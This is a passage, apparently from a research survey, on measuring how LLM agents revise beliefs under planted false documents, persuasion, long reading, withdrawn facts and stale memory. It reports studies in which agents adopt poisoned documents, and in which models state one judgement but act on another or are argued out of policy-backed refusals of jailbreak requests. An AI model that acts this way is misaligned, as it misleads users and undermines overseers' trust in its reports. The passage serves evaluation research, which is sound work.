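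The verifiers also had an easier job than the research agents. They examined one document at a time, with a web search that didn't return the planted documents and a prompt that warned them about forged web addresses. The research agents had to notice that a claim needed checking while trying to answer a different question. So the verdicts show that each claim could be checked, but not that an agent recognised it as false and used it anyway.

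*DRNOISE* tested GPT-5.4 on 100 tasks with a false document present. The agent answered 12 correctly when it had to search for the records itself, and 91 when the researchers gave it all the records. It could usually work out which claim was wrong, but when searching it had stopped before collecting the evidence. Stopping early doesn't explain every failure. In two of the three runs that the researchers examined closely, the agent gave the false answer after retrieving a record that refuted it.

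Some models noticed a conflict and followed the document anyway. Luo and colleagues found this most often in Gemini and Qwen models. Gemini and the two open models also mentioned conflicts more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user. But some models rated a document as fully plausible when asked, then objected to it when they had to use it. Asking a model directly therefore doesn't always get its most careful judgement.

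To measure the gap, a tester could again question a copy of the run, this time just after the agent reads a document, and give the copy the same search tool and search results. If the copy rejects a false claim that the original puts in its report, the agent had the means to recognise the error and didn't use them. The tester should do the same with true documents.

### Which clues about a source deserve weight

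The agents in MisKnow-Agent were more likely to adopt claims from prestigious publishers and from documents that looked like papers. That isn't a fault in itself, because papers in good journals are right more often than forum posts, and no agent can check every claim it reads.

The Bovens–Hartmann model gives a rough idea of how much such a clue should count. Take a surprising claim with a prior probability of 0.1, and assume that an unreliable source would assert it half the time. If a journal has a 0.8 chance of being reliable, its assertion should raise the agent's belief to 0.5. A forum post with a 0.3 chance should raise it only to 0.17. Even with the journal's support, the claim is as likely to be false as true, so the agent should look for more evidence, or attribute the claim to the journal instead of adopting it as the report's conclusion.

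The look of a paper is weaker evidence of reliability once language models can easily produce it. If imitations lowered the chance that a paper-like page is reliable from 0.8 to 0.4, the agent's belief should reach only 0.21. Finding the paper on the journal's own website would restore most of the lost confidence, because its presence there is much harder to fake than a layout or an institution's name.

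Relying on these clues, such as the publisher, is a mistake when a better check is available. If 92% of research groups used a feature of a chemistry program, the program's manual would almost certainly describe it. Suppose the manual would mention a real feature 95% of the time and a false one 1% of the time. An agent that starts with a belief of 0.5, searches the manual and finds nothing should lower its belief to about 0.05.

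By this standard, the agents' biggest mistake was trusting weak sources too much. In MisKnow-Agent, the open frameworks still adopted 46% of the false conclusions when the publisher was obscure, although those documents kept the form of a paper. In *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4 switched to the false answer on 83% of the tasks it could otherwise solve when the claim came from an official audit. It switched on 54% when the claim came from an anonymous forum post, even though the post was hedged and the records contradicted it.

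Models can also respond to features that carry no information, such as repetition. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts about fictional people and organisations, so the models couldn't rely on what they had already learned. The models generally favoured information from governments, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. This is a reasonable default, though a factory's manager may know more about it than a government office does. The models favoured a social media user's table over the government's when the user's table appeared twice.

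Repeating one user's table had about five times as much effect as naming two different users above a single copy. A rational reader would give more weight to the two users, since a repeated table adds no evidence. Asking the models which sources they trust wouldn't reliably predict their choices. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model called one source more credible but favoured the other when facts conflicted. A tester has to vary the source while keeping the claim the same, and see what the agent does.

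## Checking for drift as conversation and reading accumulate

An agent's views can change during a long task even if nobody urged an answer on it or planted a false document. Researchers call this drift. Suppose the purchasing manager's agent spends a day reading trade-association reports that favour domestic suppliers. By evening it may rank the four pump firms differently, and the manager may not realise that the reading affected the ranking.

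A tester can check for drift by asking the agent some questions before the task and giving it small jobs in which its choice implies a view, such as deciding which firm to ask for a quote. After the conversation or reading, the tester repeats the questions and jobs and compares the results. As in the earlier persuasion tests, the tester asks in a copy of the conversation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) used a fixed questionnaire after every turn, which also shows when a view changed.

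### What else can change an answer

An answer may change by chance. If an agent supports a policy in 80% of runs and opposes it in the other 20%, two runs will disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time without any drift. A tester should therefore ask each question many times before and after the conversation or reading, and compare the proportion of runs that give each answer instead of counting changed answers.

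Asking a model a question again can change its answer. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, took multiple-choice questions on which five copies of GPT-4o had disagreed. When they asked the copies to reconsider without any new information, 37% of the answers changed. When they showed each copy the others' answers, 47% changed, but more than half of the answers that changed had also changed without this information. Answers to these questions were unusually unstable. On a full set of 198 science questions, GPT-4o changed 9% of its answers when told only to answer again and 17% when told to reconsider.

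The wording has to stay the same too. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that open-weight models reversed their position on 16.9% of matched political questions when one side's preferred term replaced the other's, and closed models did so on 4.2%.

Any long text might affect an agent, whatever it argues. In a second group of runs, the agent should therefore read an irrelevant text of the same length. The agent in the pump case, for example, could read a gardening manual. In a third group, the agent should read equally good arguments for the other side. If both political texts move the agent in the same direction, their arguments are probably not the cause.

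### Debate, persuasion, reading and research

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the before-and-after test under four conditions in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. In the debate condition, two models argued opposite sides of a moral dilemma or of whether to answer a risky request. In the persuasion condition, one model spent ten rounds trying to change another's mind with a set technique, such as presenting facts or appealing to empathy. In the reading condition, a model summarised up to 80,000 words of political writing. In the research condition, an agent searched the web for such writing and summarised it.

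Each cell below gives the percentages of stated beliefs and of actions that changed, in that order. The persuasion column shows results for the fact-based technique.

| | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
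| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |

The researchers chose debate questions on which the models disagreed, so GPT-5's 54.7% after debate doesn't describe its opinions in general. The reading and research tests used 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control and the minimum wage. Stated beliefs moved towards the politics of the text, and moved further after conservative texts. Geng and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' starting positions, which leaned progressive and left more room to move in the conservative direction.

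Research changed stated beliefs about half as often as reading did, 8% versus 15% on average. But the research agents kept only short excerpts and summaries, partly because of copyright limits, so they had much less political text in their context. The lower rate therefore doesn't show that agents are safer when they choose their own sources.

Actions changed almost as often after research (15%) as after reading (17%), so chance could plausibly explain many of these changes. An agent that makes the same choice 85% of the time will make different choices in about 26% of paired runs, which is roughly Gemini's rate in both conditions. The researchers used political texts from both sides but no irrelevant text of equal length, and they didn't subtract the changes that asking again would produce.

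Chance is a poorer explanation for the changes during persuasion. When the researchers varied the conversation's length from two to ten rounds, GPT-5 and Claude changed their stated beliefs early, while their actions kept changing as the conversation went on. Random variation wouldn't grow with the number of rounds. A tester who only asks for opinions, or stops after a few exchanges, could miss the later change in an agent's actions.

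The jobs need careful design as well. In one, the agent processed a traveller who arrived at a border with missing documents. It refused entry, and the model judging its actions classified this as support for stricter immigration controls. An official of any political view might have done the same, so a job reveals more about the agent's views if the rules allow either choice.

To test whether the texts' arguments caused the shifts, the researchers removed up to 200 sentences most closely related to each survey question. Grok 4 still changed its answer in 83–90% of cases after reading conservative texts, compared with 90% before the cuts. These rates are far above 27% because this test used only ten questions and six texts. The researchers conclude that broad framing matters more than specific information. But when Grok 4 read only the related sentences, it changed its answer in 77–90% of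 cases, nearly as often as after the full texts. Either the related sentences or the rest of the text may have been enough to change its answers, or Grok 4 may have changed many of them after reading any text. Testing it with an irrelevant text would have helped distinguish these explanations.

### Evidence from newer models

All the models in that study date from 2025, and developers have since replaced them. The closest test on 2026 models, *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), found much less change. Groups of two or three models, drawn from three GPT-5.6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, debated 50 opinion questions from international surveys. Models ended with the answer they started with in 92–97% of comparisons. When Qian secretly told one model to oppose its partner, the partner changed its answer in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without that instruction.

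Newer models may be steadier, but the tests also differed. Qian's debates lasted four or five turns and the models often agreed, whereas Geng's team had selected for disagreement. Qian's models also had their own first answers in view. For Qwen3.8-27B, having its answer in view raised the probability it gave to that option from 46% to 93%. Kumaran and colleagues found a similar effect in Gemma. A tester should therefore run the final questions both with and without the agent's first answers in view.

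Qian also ran a separate check with the kind of control that the reading study lacked. Qwen rated its earlier written position on a seven-point scale after reading either the other model's argument or neutral filler of about the same length. When both models were expressing mild disagreement, the rating averaged 5.8 after the argument and 6.7 after the filler. The argument weakened Qwen's endorsement of its own reasons, though Qwen rarely changed its answer.

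Another study shows how misleading a test without controls can be. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) gave ten copies of a model different opinions on subsidies for electric cars, then surveyed them over 20 rounds of discussion. On a scale from −1 to 1, the spread of opinion among copies of Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.47 to 0.16. It fell to 0.14 when the copies answered the surveys without any discussion, so the drop after discussion doesn't show that the copies persuaded each other.

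Discussion did matter when the researchers gave the copies firmly committed characters. Every copy of Claude Opus 5 stayed on its assigned side without discussion, but only 60% did with discussion. Copies of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash remained in two separate camps with or without discussion. Because the researchers assigned these opinions, the result shows how well a model keeps to a role, which may differ from how firmly it holds its own view.

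In *PoliticsBench* (2026), eight models' average political scores moved by no more than 8.5 points on a 200-point scale during role-play. This is only weak evidence of stability, because individual answers can move in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged. None of these studies repeats the experiment with long political texts, and Grok 4's 27.2% shouldn't be used as an estimate for a current model.

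### Whether persuasion affects unrelated work

A change of opinion could also affect how an agent does an unrelated job. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Propagation in LLM Agents*, asked small models for their views on issues such as whether social media companies should be liable for users' posts. They then gave each model a one-sentence argument for the opposite view, asked whether it agreed, and had it explain how it would apply the view in future. The agent then wrote code or researched an unrelated subject on the web in the same conversation.

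The paper's first version compared agents that had changed their view with agents that hadn't. Across three models, the researchers found no statistically significant difference in coding time, revisions or web research. After being persuaded, agents searched more under some assigned personas and less under others.

The researchers found a clearer effect when they wrote the belief into the agents' instructions for web research instead of arguing for it. Agents told that they believed a claim made an average of 27% fewer searches and visited 17% fewer pages per task than agents told to stay neutral.

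| What came before the task | Seconds | Searches | Pages | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 83 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| Neutral conversation | 61 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Argument, view changed | 95 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| Argument, view unchanged | 98 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| "Stay neutral" instruction | 103 | 4.3 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| "You believe this" instruction | – | 3.2 | 4.4 | – |
| "You don't believe this" instruction | – | 4.4 | 5.2 | – |

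The instruction to stay neutral affected searches more than the belief did. It raised them from 2.5 to 4.3, and agents with a belief still searched more than agents given no extra text. The belief prompt also told agents to let the belief influence how they judged trade-offs, so they might have searched less than the neutral group because they were following that instruction. However, agents told to act on their disbelief behaved much like the neutral group, which is evidence against that explanation.

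The revised version instead emphasises that agents spent 56% longer on web research and visited 16% more websites after reading an argument than after a neutral conversation. Most of this gap arose because the neutral conversation made agents quicker and less thorough. Compared with agents given no extra text, those that read an argument took 15% longer and visited about the same number of websites. Whether they had accepted the argument made almost no difference.

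Earlier conversation can change how an agent works, but Jeong and colleagues provide little evidence that adopted opinions cause the change. They tested GPT-4.1 nano and two models of 8 and 12 billion parameters on five tasks of each kind, and a stronger agent might behave differently. A tester should at least include both a neutral conversation and no conversation as controls, since using either one alone would have led to a different conclusion here.

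### When a shift is a fault

A high rate of change isn't bad in itself. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) distinguishes changes in users' beliefs caused by new evidence from drift caused by someone's repeated nudging. The distinction works for agents too. The manager's agent has learned something if it lowers its opinion of a firm after reading delivery records, or if it corrects an out-of-date note in its memory.

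Where the right answer is known, a tester can count improvements and new errors separately. In Hao and colleagues' study, 487 answers changed only after GPT-4o read the other copies' reasoning. Of these, 146 went from wrong to right, 166 from right to wrong, and the rest from one wrong answer to another. A change prompted by reasoning can therefore still be a mistake. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) attributes 69% of another model's influence to its reasoning and the rest to its stated answer, but that reasoning may be bad.

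Some of GPT-5's changes after debate may have been improvements. Half the questions in that condition concerned risky requests, taken from a collection designed to get around models' safety training. Claude often refused such requests, and Geng's team suggests that its refusals helped persuade GPT-5 that the requests were harmful. The score counted a move from helping to refusing as a shift, even when the request was harmful and refusing was the right decision. Changes on these requests should be judged against the developer's policy, and an agent that abandons that policy in response to a clever argument has a fault even if its reasoning sounds open-minded.

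Moral and political questions often have neither an answer key nor a policy. One workable standard is symmetry: arguments of equal quality for opposite sides should have equal and opposite effects. The tester has to measure those effects on a suitable scale. Suppose an agent gives 80% support to a policy, which is odds of 4 to 1. A text that doubles the odds raises its support to 89%, and an equally strong opposing text that halves them lowers it to 67%. The changes are 9 and 13 points, although the agent has treated the texts alike. Log-odds, L = ln[p/(1 − p)], remove this distortion:

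Asymmetry = (L_for − L_neutral) + (L_against − L_neutral)

L_for and L_against are the agent's log-odds after reading each side, and L_neutral is its log-odds after reading an irrelevant text of equal length. An asymmetry of zero means the two sides had equal influence. The percentage of changed answers can't measure this asymmetry, because an agent that already gives the progressive answer to most questions has few left to change in that direction.

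Real books are a poor basis for this comparison because one author may argue better than the other. A fairer comparison would use pairs of texts written with the same structure and kinds of evidence, and have readers from both sides rate their quality.

An agent that agreed with whatever it had just read would also score zero. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) describes something close to this. Models gave consistent answers over repeated runs, but agreed more after supporting arguments and less after opposing ones. A tester can detect this by replacing the best reasons in each text with irrelevant ones while keeping the length and tone. An agent that weighs arguments should change its view less after reading the weakened text than after reading the original. It should also reach about the same view after reading both sides in either order.

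How far an agent's view should move depends partly on what it expected to read. An agent that opens a trade association's report on domestic suppliers can predict that the report will favour them. By the martingale property, that predictable slant shouldn't change its view, and only arguments stronger or weaker than it expected should. Writing for AIhub, Geng asks which beliefs should stay fixed as an agent gains experience. A day of one-sided reading could reasonably change the purchasing agent's estimate of delivery times if the reports contain good data. But the manager decides how much weight the agent gives to buying domestically, and no amount of reading should change that without her agreement.

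## Checking whether withdrawn and outdated information is dropped correctly

An agent also has to stop relying on withdrawn or outdated information. It should drop conclusions that relied only on that information and keep those that still have other support. Doyle's truth maintenance system stored the reasons for its conclusions, but a language model has to infer them from text.

A test needs cases of both kinds, because otherwise an agent could pass by dropping every conclusion or by keeping every one.

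### Withdrawing a reason

In the simplest test by Park and colleagues, a model chooses between three candidates. The rule is to pick the one with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. A scores 7, B scores 9, C scores 5, and B has priority, so the answer is B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. B is still the right answer, because 9 is the highest score. In a matching case, A and B swap scores, so withdrawing B's priority should change the answer from B to A.

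The researchers gave this task and three others to ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In bAbI, the model uses reports of people's movements to work out where a person is. In FOLIO and ProofWriter, it decides whether a statement follows from a set of facts and rules. After the withdrawal, each model answered once directly and once after writing a brief reason. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

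| | First answer | Should stay: direct | Should stay: with reason | Should change: direct | Should change: with reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate selection | 100.0 | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

The selection task gives the clearest result because the models almost never got the first answer wrong. They often got it wrong on the two logic tasks, so some of their later errors there come from weak logic alone. In the bAbI cases where the answer should stay the same, the answer never depended on the withdrawn report. These cases therefore test whether a model ignores an irrelevant withdrawal, not whether it finds other support for its answer.

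The average was 46.7%, but the models varied widely. Three models kept the right candidate less than 6% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B did so at least 89% of the time.

The 93.1% probably makes the models look better than they are. Some treated withdrawing a candidate's priority as removing the candidate. In one case, candidate S had priority and a score of 837. After the priority was withdrawn, two Gemma models chose X for having "the highest score at 774", although S's score was higher. A model that always made this mistake would still be right in every case where the answer should change. FOLIO and ProofWriter allow a similar shortcut, because the new answer is always "Unknown".

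Having the models write a brief reason raised accuracy by 13 to 28 points where the answer should stay the same. On the selection task, Qwen3 14B went from 17% to 97.5%, but Mistral 7B stayed below 10%. Gemma 3 4B improved from 62% to 97.5% where the answer should stay the same but fell from 56% to 43% where it should change, so it partly replaced one kind of error with the other. The study didn't include the strongest current models, which can reason at much greater length.

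Telling five of the models to judge from the remaining evidence raised accuracy by 3.2 points on average in cases where the answer should stay the same, and general advice to be careful raised it by 1.4 points. Fine-tuning on such cases had a much larger effect.

Park and colleagues also tried to find out which earlier text the models were using. Models draw on earlier text through a mechanism called attention, which the researchers blocked between the last position in the prompt and either the original evidence or the model's first answer. On the selection task, when the answer should have stayed the same, accuracy was 12.3 points lower with the evidence blocked and 0.9 points higher with the first answer blocked. This suggests that the models relied more on the evidence than on their first answer, but the other tasks showed no consistent difference between the two kinds of blocking.

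These tests can't show whether a model reconsidered the evidence. Other positions in the prompt, and each word the model generated after the first, could still use the blocked text. The blocked and unblocked runs also started from separately generated first answers, so some of the difference may not be due to the blocking.

### Earlier tests of revision

Older tests mostly added information instead of withdrawing it. *Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) introduced Belief-R, a dataset based on a 1989 psychology experiment by Ruth Byrne. A model reads that if a woman has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library, and that she has an essay to finish. It should conclude that she will study late. It then reads one more sentence. If that sentence is "If the library stays open then she will study late in the library", the model should change its conclusion to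 "she may or may not". If the sentence is about having textbooks to read, which is only another reason to study, the model should keep its conclusion.

The researchers tested about 30 models, which generally struggled. Models that were good at giving up a conclusion when necessary were often worse at keeping it when no change was needed.

The answer key follows what most people conclude rather than strict logic. Logically, "she will study late" still follows from the first two sentences, because the sentence about the library doesn't mean that she can study *only* if it stays open. A model that keeps the conclusion may be taking the question's wording, "necessarily had to follow", literally. For an agent, the human reading is usually more useful. A manager who says "if the port stays open, they can deliver by June" is probably warning that it might close.

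*DeltaLogic* (2026) tests models by removing premises. Some small models kept their old answers, some switched to uncertain answers, and others revised mostly correctly but occasionally changed an answer they should have kept. Park and colleagues note that removing support in this test always makes the right answer "Unknown". The test therefore can't detect when a model drops a conclusion that something else still supports.

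### Changes that nobody announces

People rarely tell an assistant that something they said months ago is no longer true. A user who once said they cycle to work may later ask how to recover from a broken leg, without mentioning that they can't cycle for now. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which a later remark implicitly invalidates an earlier one, and places both remarks in chat histories of up to 150,000 tokens.

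In some scenarios, both remarks concern the same fact. A user who lived in Seattle, for example, sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In others, such as the broken leg, a change in one fact has consequences for another. The researchers tested each scenario with three separate questions:

- **Noticing:** does the user still cycle to work?
- **Rejecting a false premise:** since the user cycles every day, can you plan the bike's maintenance?
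- **Acting:** can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

Each cell below gives the percentage of correct responses when both remarks concern the same fact, followed by the percentage when the change has an indirect consequence.

| | Noticing | Rejecting a false premise | Acting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
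| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41 / 25 | 1.5 / 1.5 | 42 / 23.5 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o mini with LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMem | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

When asked directly, Qwen3.5 27B identified 76% of the same-fact changes, but it acted on only 39%. So in at least 37% of the same-fact scenarios, it failed to act on a change it could identify. The true share could be higher, because a model can act correctly in a scenario where it fails the direct question. When the consequence was indirect, GPT-5.4 acted correctly more often than it identified the change. Testers should therefore compare the answers scenario by scenario instead of subtracting averages.

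Most models almost never rejected the false premise. ELEPHANT also measures this tendency to accept false premises, but here the conversation contained the information that contradicted the premise.

Every scenario contains a real change, so STALE doesn't test whether an agent also discards memories that are still valid. CUPMem, the researchers' own memory system, decides whether to keep, replace or retire old entries as new information arrives, and its high scores might partly come from retiring too many. A tester could check for this by adding messages that sound relevant but change nothing, such as a question about a friend's broken leg.

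Some of the expected inferences are also uncertain. In one scenario, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat, and the expected answer is that the user no longer lives there. The user could be on holiday, so it would be better to ask than to assume a move. The models date from early 2026 or before, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

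### Following a user's changing views

A user's views can change as well as their circumstances, and an agent that relies on last month's view may misrepresent the user. Myakala and colleagues' BeliefShift benchmark contains 2,400 simulated histories, each with 10 to 50 sessions about health, politics, personal values and products. Annotators rated the user's views after each session on scales from −1 to 1, and the benchmark tested how well seven models from 2024 could predict these ratings.

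The researchers report a trade-off between following real changes of view and resisting drift, but across the seven models the two scores tend to rise together, with a correlation of about 0.5. The trade-off does appear when comparing two of the models. With retrieval of earlier sessions, GPT-4o scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet for following changes caused by new evidence (0.83 versus 0.74) but lower for resisting drift (0.61 versus 0.81).

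The drift score is also doubtful. It falls when a model's estimate moves in the same direction as the user's actual view in a session without new evidence, which can penalise a model for following the user correctly. The models also predicted views in conversations that had already been written, so the score can't show whether they would have nudged a real user.

The benchmark's Evidence Sensitivity Index is more useful. It is the share of sessions with new evidence in which the model substantially changed its estimate, minus the share of sessions without new evidence in which it did so. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63 and GPT-4o 0.42, and an agent that always or never changed its estimate would score 0. However, the index doesn't measure whether the estimate moved in the right direction.

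### Why agents keep outdated beliefs

An outdated belief can survive because of what the agent stores, what it retrieves, what else is in its context, or how the user phrases the question. Researchers have tested the effects of storage, retrieval, and context by changing the memory or the context directly, but the evidence on phrasing comes from comparing different questions.

If an agent saves a conclusion separately from the fact behind it, correcting the fact leaves the conclusion unchanged. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, tested this with an assistant that answered yes-or-no questions about a supply chain and saved its answers. After they corrected a false source fact, the assistant was right 90.7% of the time with the outdated conclusion still in memory and 99.6% with it removed. When they instead replaced the conclusion with an unrelated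 one of the same length, accuracy was 99.1%, so a shorter prompt doesn't explain the gain.

Deleting every conclusion that depended on the false fact would have been excessive, because only about a quarter of them were wrong after the correction. For example, a conclusion that either of two facts can support on its own still holds when one of them is withdrawn.

A stored conclusion can also become wrong even if everything recorded was true at the time. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent remembers that a software library passed verification. The library uses a model signed with a certain key. Many sessions later, the user mentions that someone has revoked the key, but doesn't name the library. When its memory stored facts separately, an agent running on GPT-6 Luna published 62% of the items that had become unsafe in this indirect way.

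When the retrieved notes contained nothing about the failed component, the agent published 645 of the 657 items that it decided on without a new check. Better judgement alone would not have fixed this, because the notes would have looked the same if the items had still been safe. The rate fell to 0.3% when the memory recorded what each verdict depended on and withdrew the verdict if any of those things failed. But this relies on complete records. When the user mentioned a dependency in a different session from the verdict, the rate was 9.4% if the dependency came first and 22.1% if it came later.

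In a smaller test, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, supplied the dependencies in advance and asked 300 questions. Wrong answers rose from 3 to 11 when they switched off the step that passes a change on to dependent memories, but the difference was not statistically significant. *MemDerive* (2026) reports that current memory systems rarely pass on changes that nobody stated outright.

Many memory systems retrieve the notes most similar to the question, and an outdated note can be as similar as a current one. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with real facts that had changed, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for. A standard similarity search ranked an outdated version of the fact first for 53% of questions.

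Sorting the two closest matches by date put the current version first for 92.5% of questions but left the old version in the results. With these results, answer accuracy rose only from 61% to 68% for GLM-4.6 and fell from 56% to 33% for Qwen2.5 14B.

Some memory systems identify outdated facts but don't use this information when retrieving facts. Graphiti, for example, marked most replaced facts as invalid, but its default search ignored the marks and returned a current fact first only 35% of the time. When Murshed changed the search to use the marks, the figure rose to 83%.

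**Old text left in context.** Murshed also compared two memory systems that always returned the same first result, but only one removed old versions from the remaining results. Qwen2.5 14B answered correctly 33% of the time when old versions remained and 98% when they were removed. But the notes didn't show their dates, so the model had little way of knowing which version was current. Once Murshed displayed the year, the model scored 98% with both systems.

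Dates helped much less in Ahmed and colleagues' test, where each model saw only the outdated document and had no newer one to compare it with.

Old text can mislead a model even when the order is clear. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replace lower ones. When the statements were the current fact and three unrelated ones, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B both answered all 74 questions correctly. When the old version of the fact replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 7B and 87.8% for Qwen3 14B. In every new error, the model gave the old answer.

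In that test, the old statement often matched the real world and the new one was invented, such as the claim that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*. The models may have relied on what they learned in training. Tests with lists of repeatedly updated values suggest that the old text itself also causes errors. *Unable to Forget* (2025) found that wrong answers were usually earlier values of the same item, and that they came from further back as the number of updates grew. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), earlier values interfered with later ones more than the reverse in all 39 models, and more than 97% of the wrong answers showed no sign of uncertainty.

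**Questions that assume the old state.** Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 92% of the same-fact changes in STALE when asked directly, but rejected only 30% of the questions that assumed the old fact was still true. Part of the problem can arise in retrieval. Chao and colleagues found that LightMem ranked the old memory first for 84.5% of questions with a false premise, but for only 25.5% of questions that didn't mention the old or new fact. Even when the results for a false-premise question included the new information, LightMem's answers failed 99% of the time, so retrieval doesn't fully explain the problem.

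The questions differed in more than their premises, since one might ask for a maintenance plan and another for a commute plan. To isolate the premise's effect, a tester could ask for the same commute plan with and without the words "since I cycle every day".

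## Measuring whether beliefs move too little or too much

An agent can change its mind in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Suppose the purchasing manager's agent thinks there is a 50% chance that a pump firm's second line is running, and a trade magazine then reports that it is. If the report justifies a belief of 60%, an agent that moves to 51% has updated too little and one that moves to 90% has updated too much. To measure such errors, a tester needs to record the agent's beliefs before and after each piece of evidence.

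### How to record an agent's beliefs

The simplest method is to ask the agent for a probability at each step. The forecasting agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) already records one, along with the main evidence on each side and the questions it still has to answer, so the tester gets a series of probabilities without extra effort. But the agent can see its earlier figures, and Kumaran and colleagues found that models are less likely to change an answer when they can see it. The tester can avoid this problem by asking for each probability in a separate copy of the conversation.

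The probabilities also have to be consistent with each other, or there is little point in comparing them with Bayes' rule. For example, an agent shouldn't think delivery by June is more likely than delivery by August, or give the same event two probabilities because the wording changed. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) checks for consistency before making the comparison. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that changes in wording had much less effect on the most capable models. It also found that models' beliefs shift as they reason, so a tester should ask for probabilities at the same point in the reasoning every time.

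Testers can measure some models' beliefs without asking for a number. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability that each model assigned to each option's letter. They repeated each question with the answers rotated and averaged the results, because models can favour an option for its position.

A model's choices can also be evidence of what it believes. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether stated probabilities account for what models do. They asked four models for the probability that a patient had a condition, and in a separate conversation asked them to diagnose the patient or defer. If the stated probability contained everything the model knew, the model's choice would add no information about whether the patient was ill. The choice did add information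 in all 16 combinations of model and medical task. Including it reduced the error in predicting the illness by an average of 5–6% for DeepSeek-R1 and two settings of GPT-5, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. This suggests that the better models' stated probabilities left out fairly little of what they knew.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict hidden facts about a game, such as an opponent's card, from this activity. For four of the five facts they tested, the classifiers were more accurate than the model's own statements. To test whether the model relied on this information, they pushed its internal activity in the direction the classifier had found. In one game, the model's play changed as expected in about 70% of trials, compared with the 50% expected by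 chance. In another game, the result was no better than chance.

The remaining method is to have a second model read the agent's reasoning and estimate its belief at each step. The two largest studies of belief change both use this method, and the second model's errors affect each study's results differently.

### The Martingale Score

A rational agent can't predict which way its own belief will move, and He and colleagues turned this martingale property into a score. They record an earlier and a later belief for many questions and fit a straight line to the changes:

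Change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × earlier belief + error

The Martingale Score is the slope, β₁, which should be zero for a rational agent. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which is entrenchment. With a score of 0.1, a belief of 0.8 will on average rise by 0.05 more than a belief of 0.3, or fall by 0.05 less. A negative score means that beliefs tend to move back towards the average, as they would if the agent had earlier moved them too far.

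The score misses any change that affects all beliefs equally. If a day of reading advertisements makes an agent ten points more confident in every claim, the slope is still zero, so a tester should report the average change as well.

It also misses a first update that is too large or too small. Suppose that in the opening example the magazine was equally likely to report that the line was closed, which should have lowered the agent's belief to 40%. An agent that moves to 90% or 10% instead still has an average change of zero, as it should, and the mistake only shows up later. Claims that the agent puts at 90% are true 60% of the time, so further evidence will on average lower those beliefs and make the slope negative. An agent that moves only to 51% or 49% will tend to keep moving in the same direction, which makes the slope positive. A tester therefore needs to record the agent's belief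 at least three times per question.

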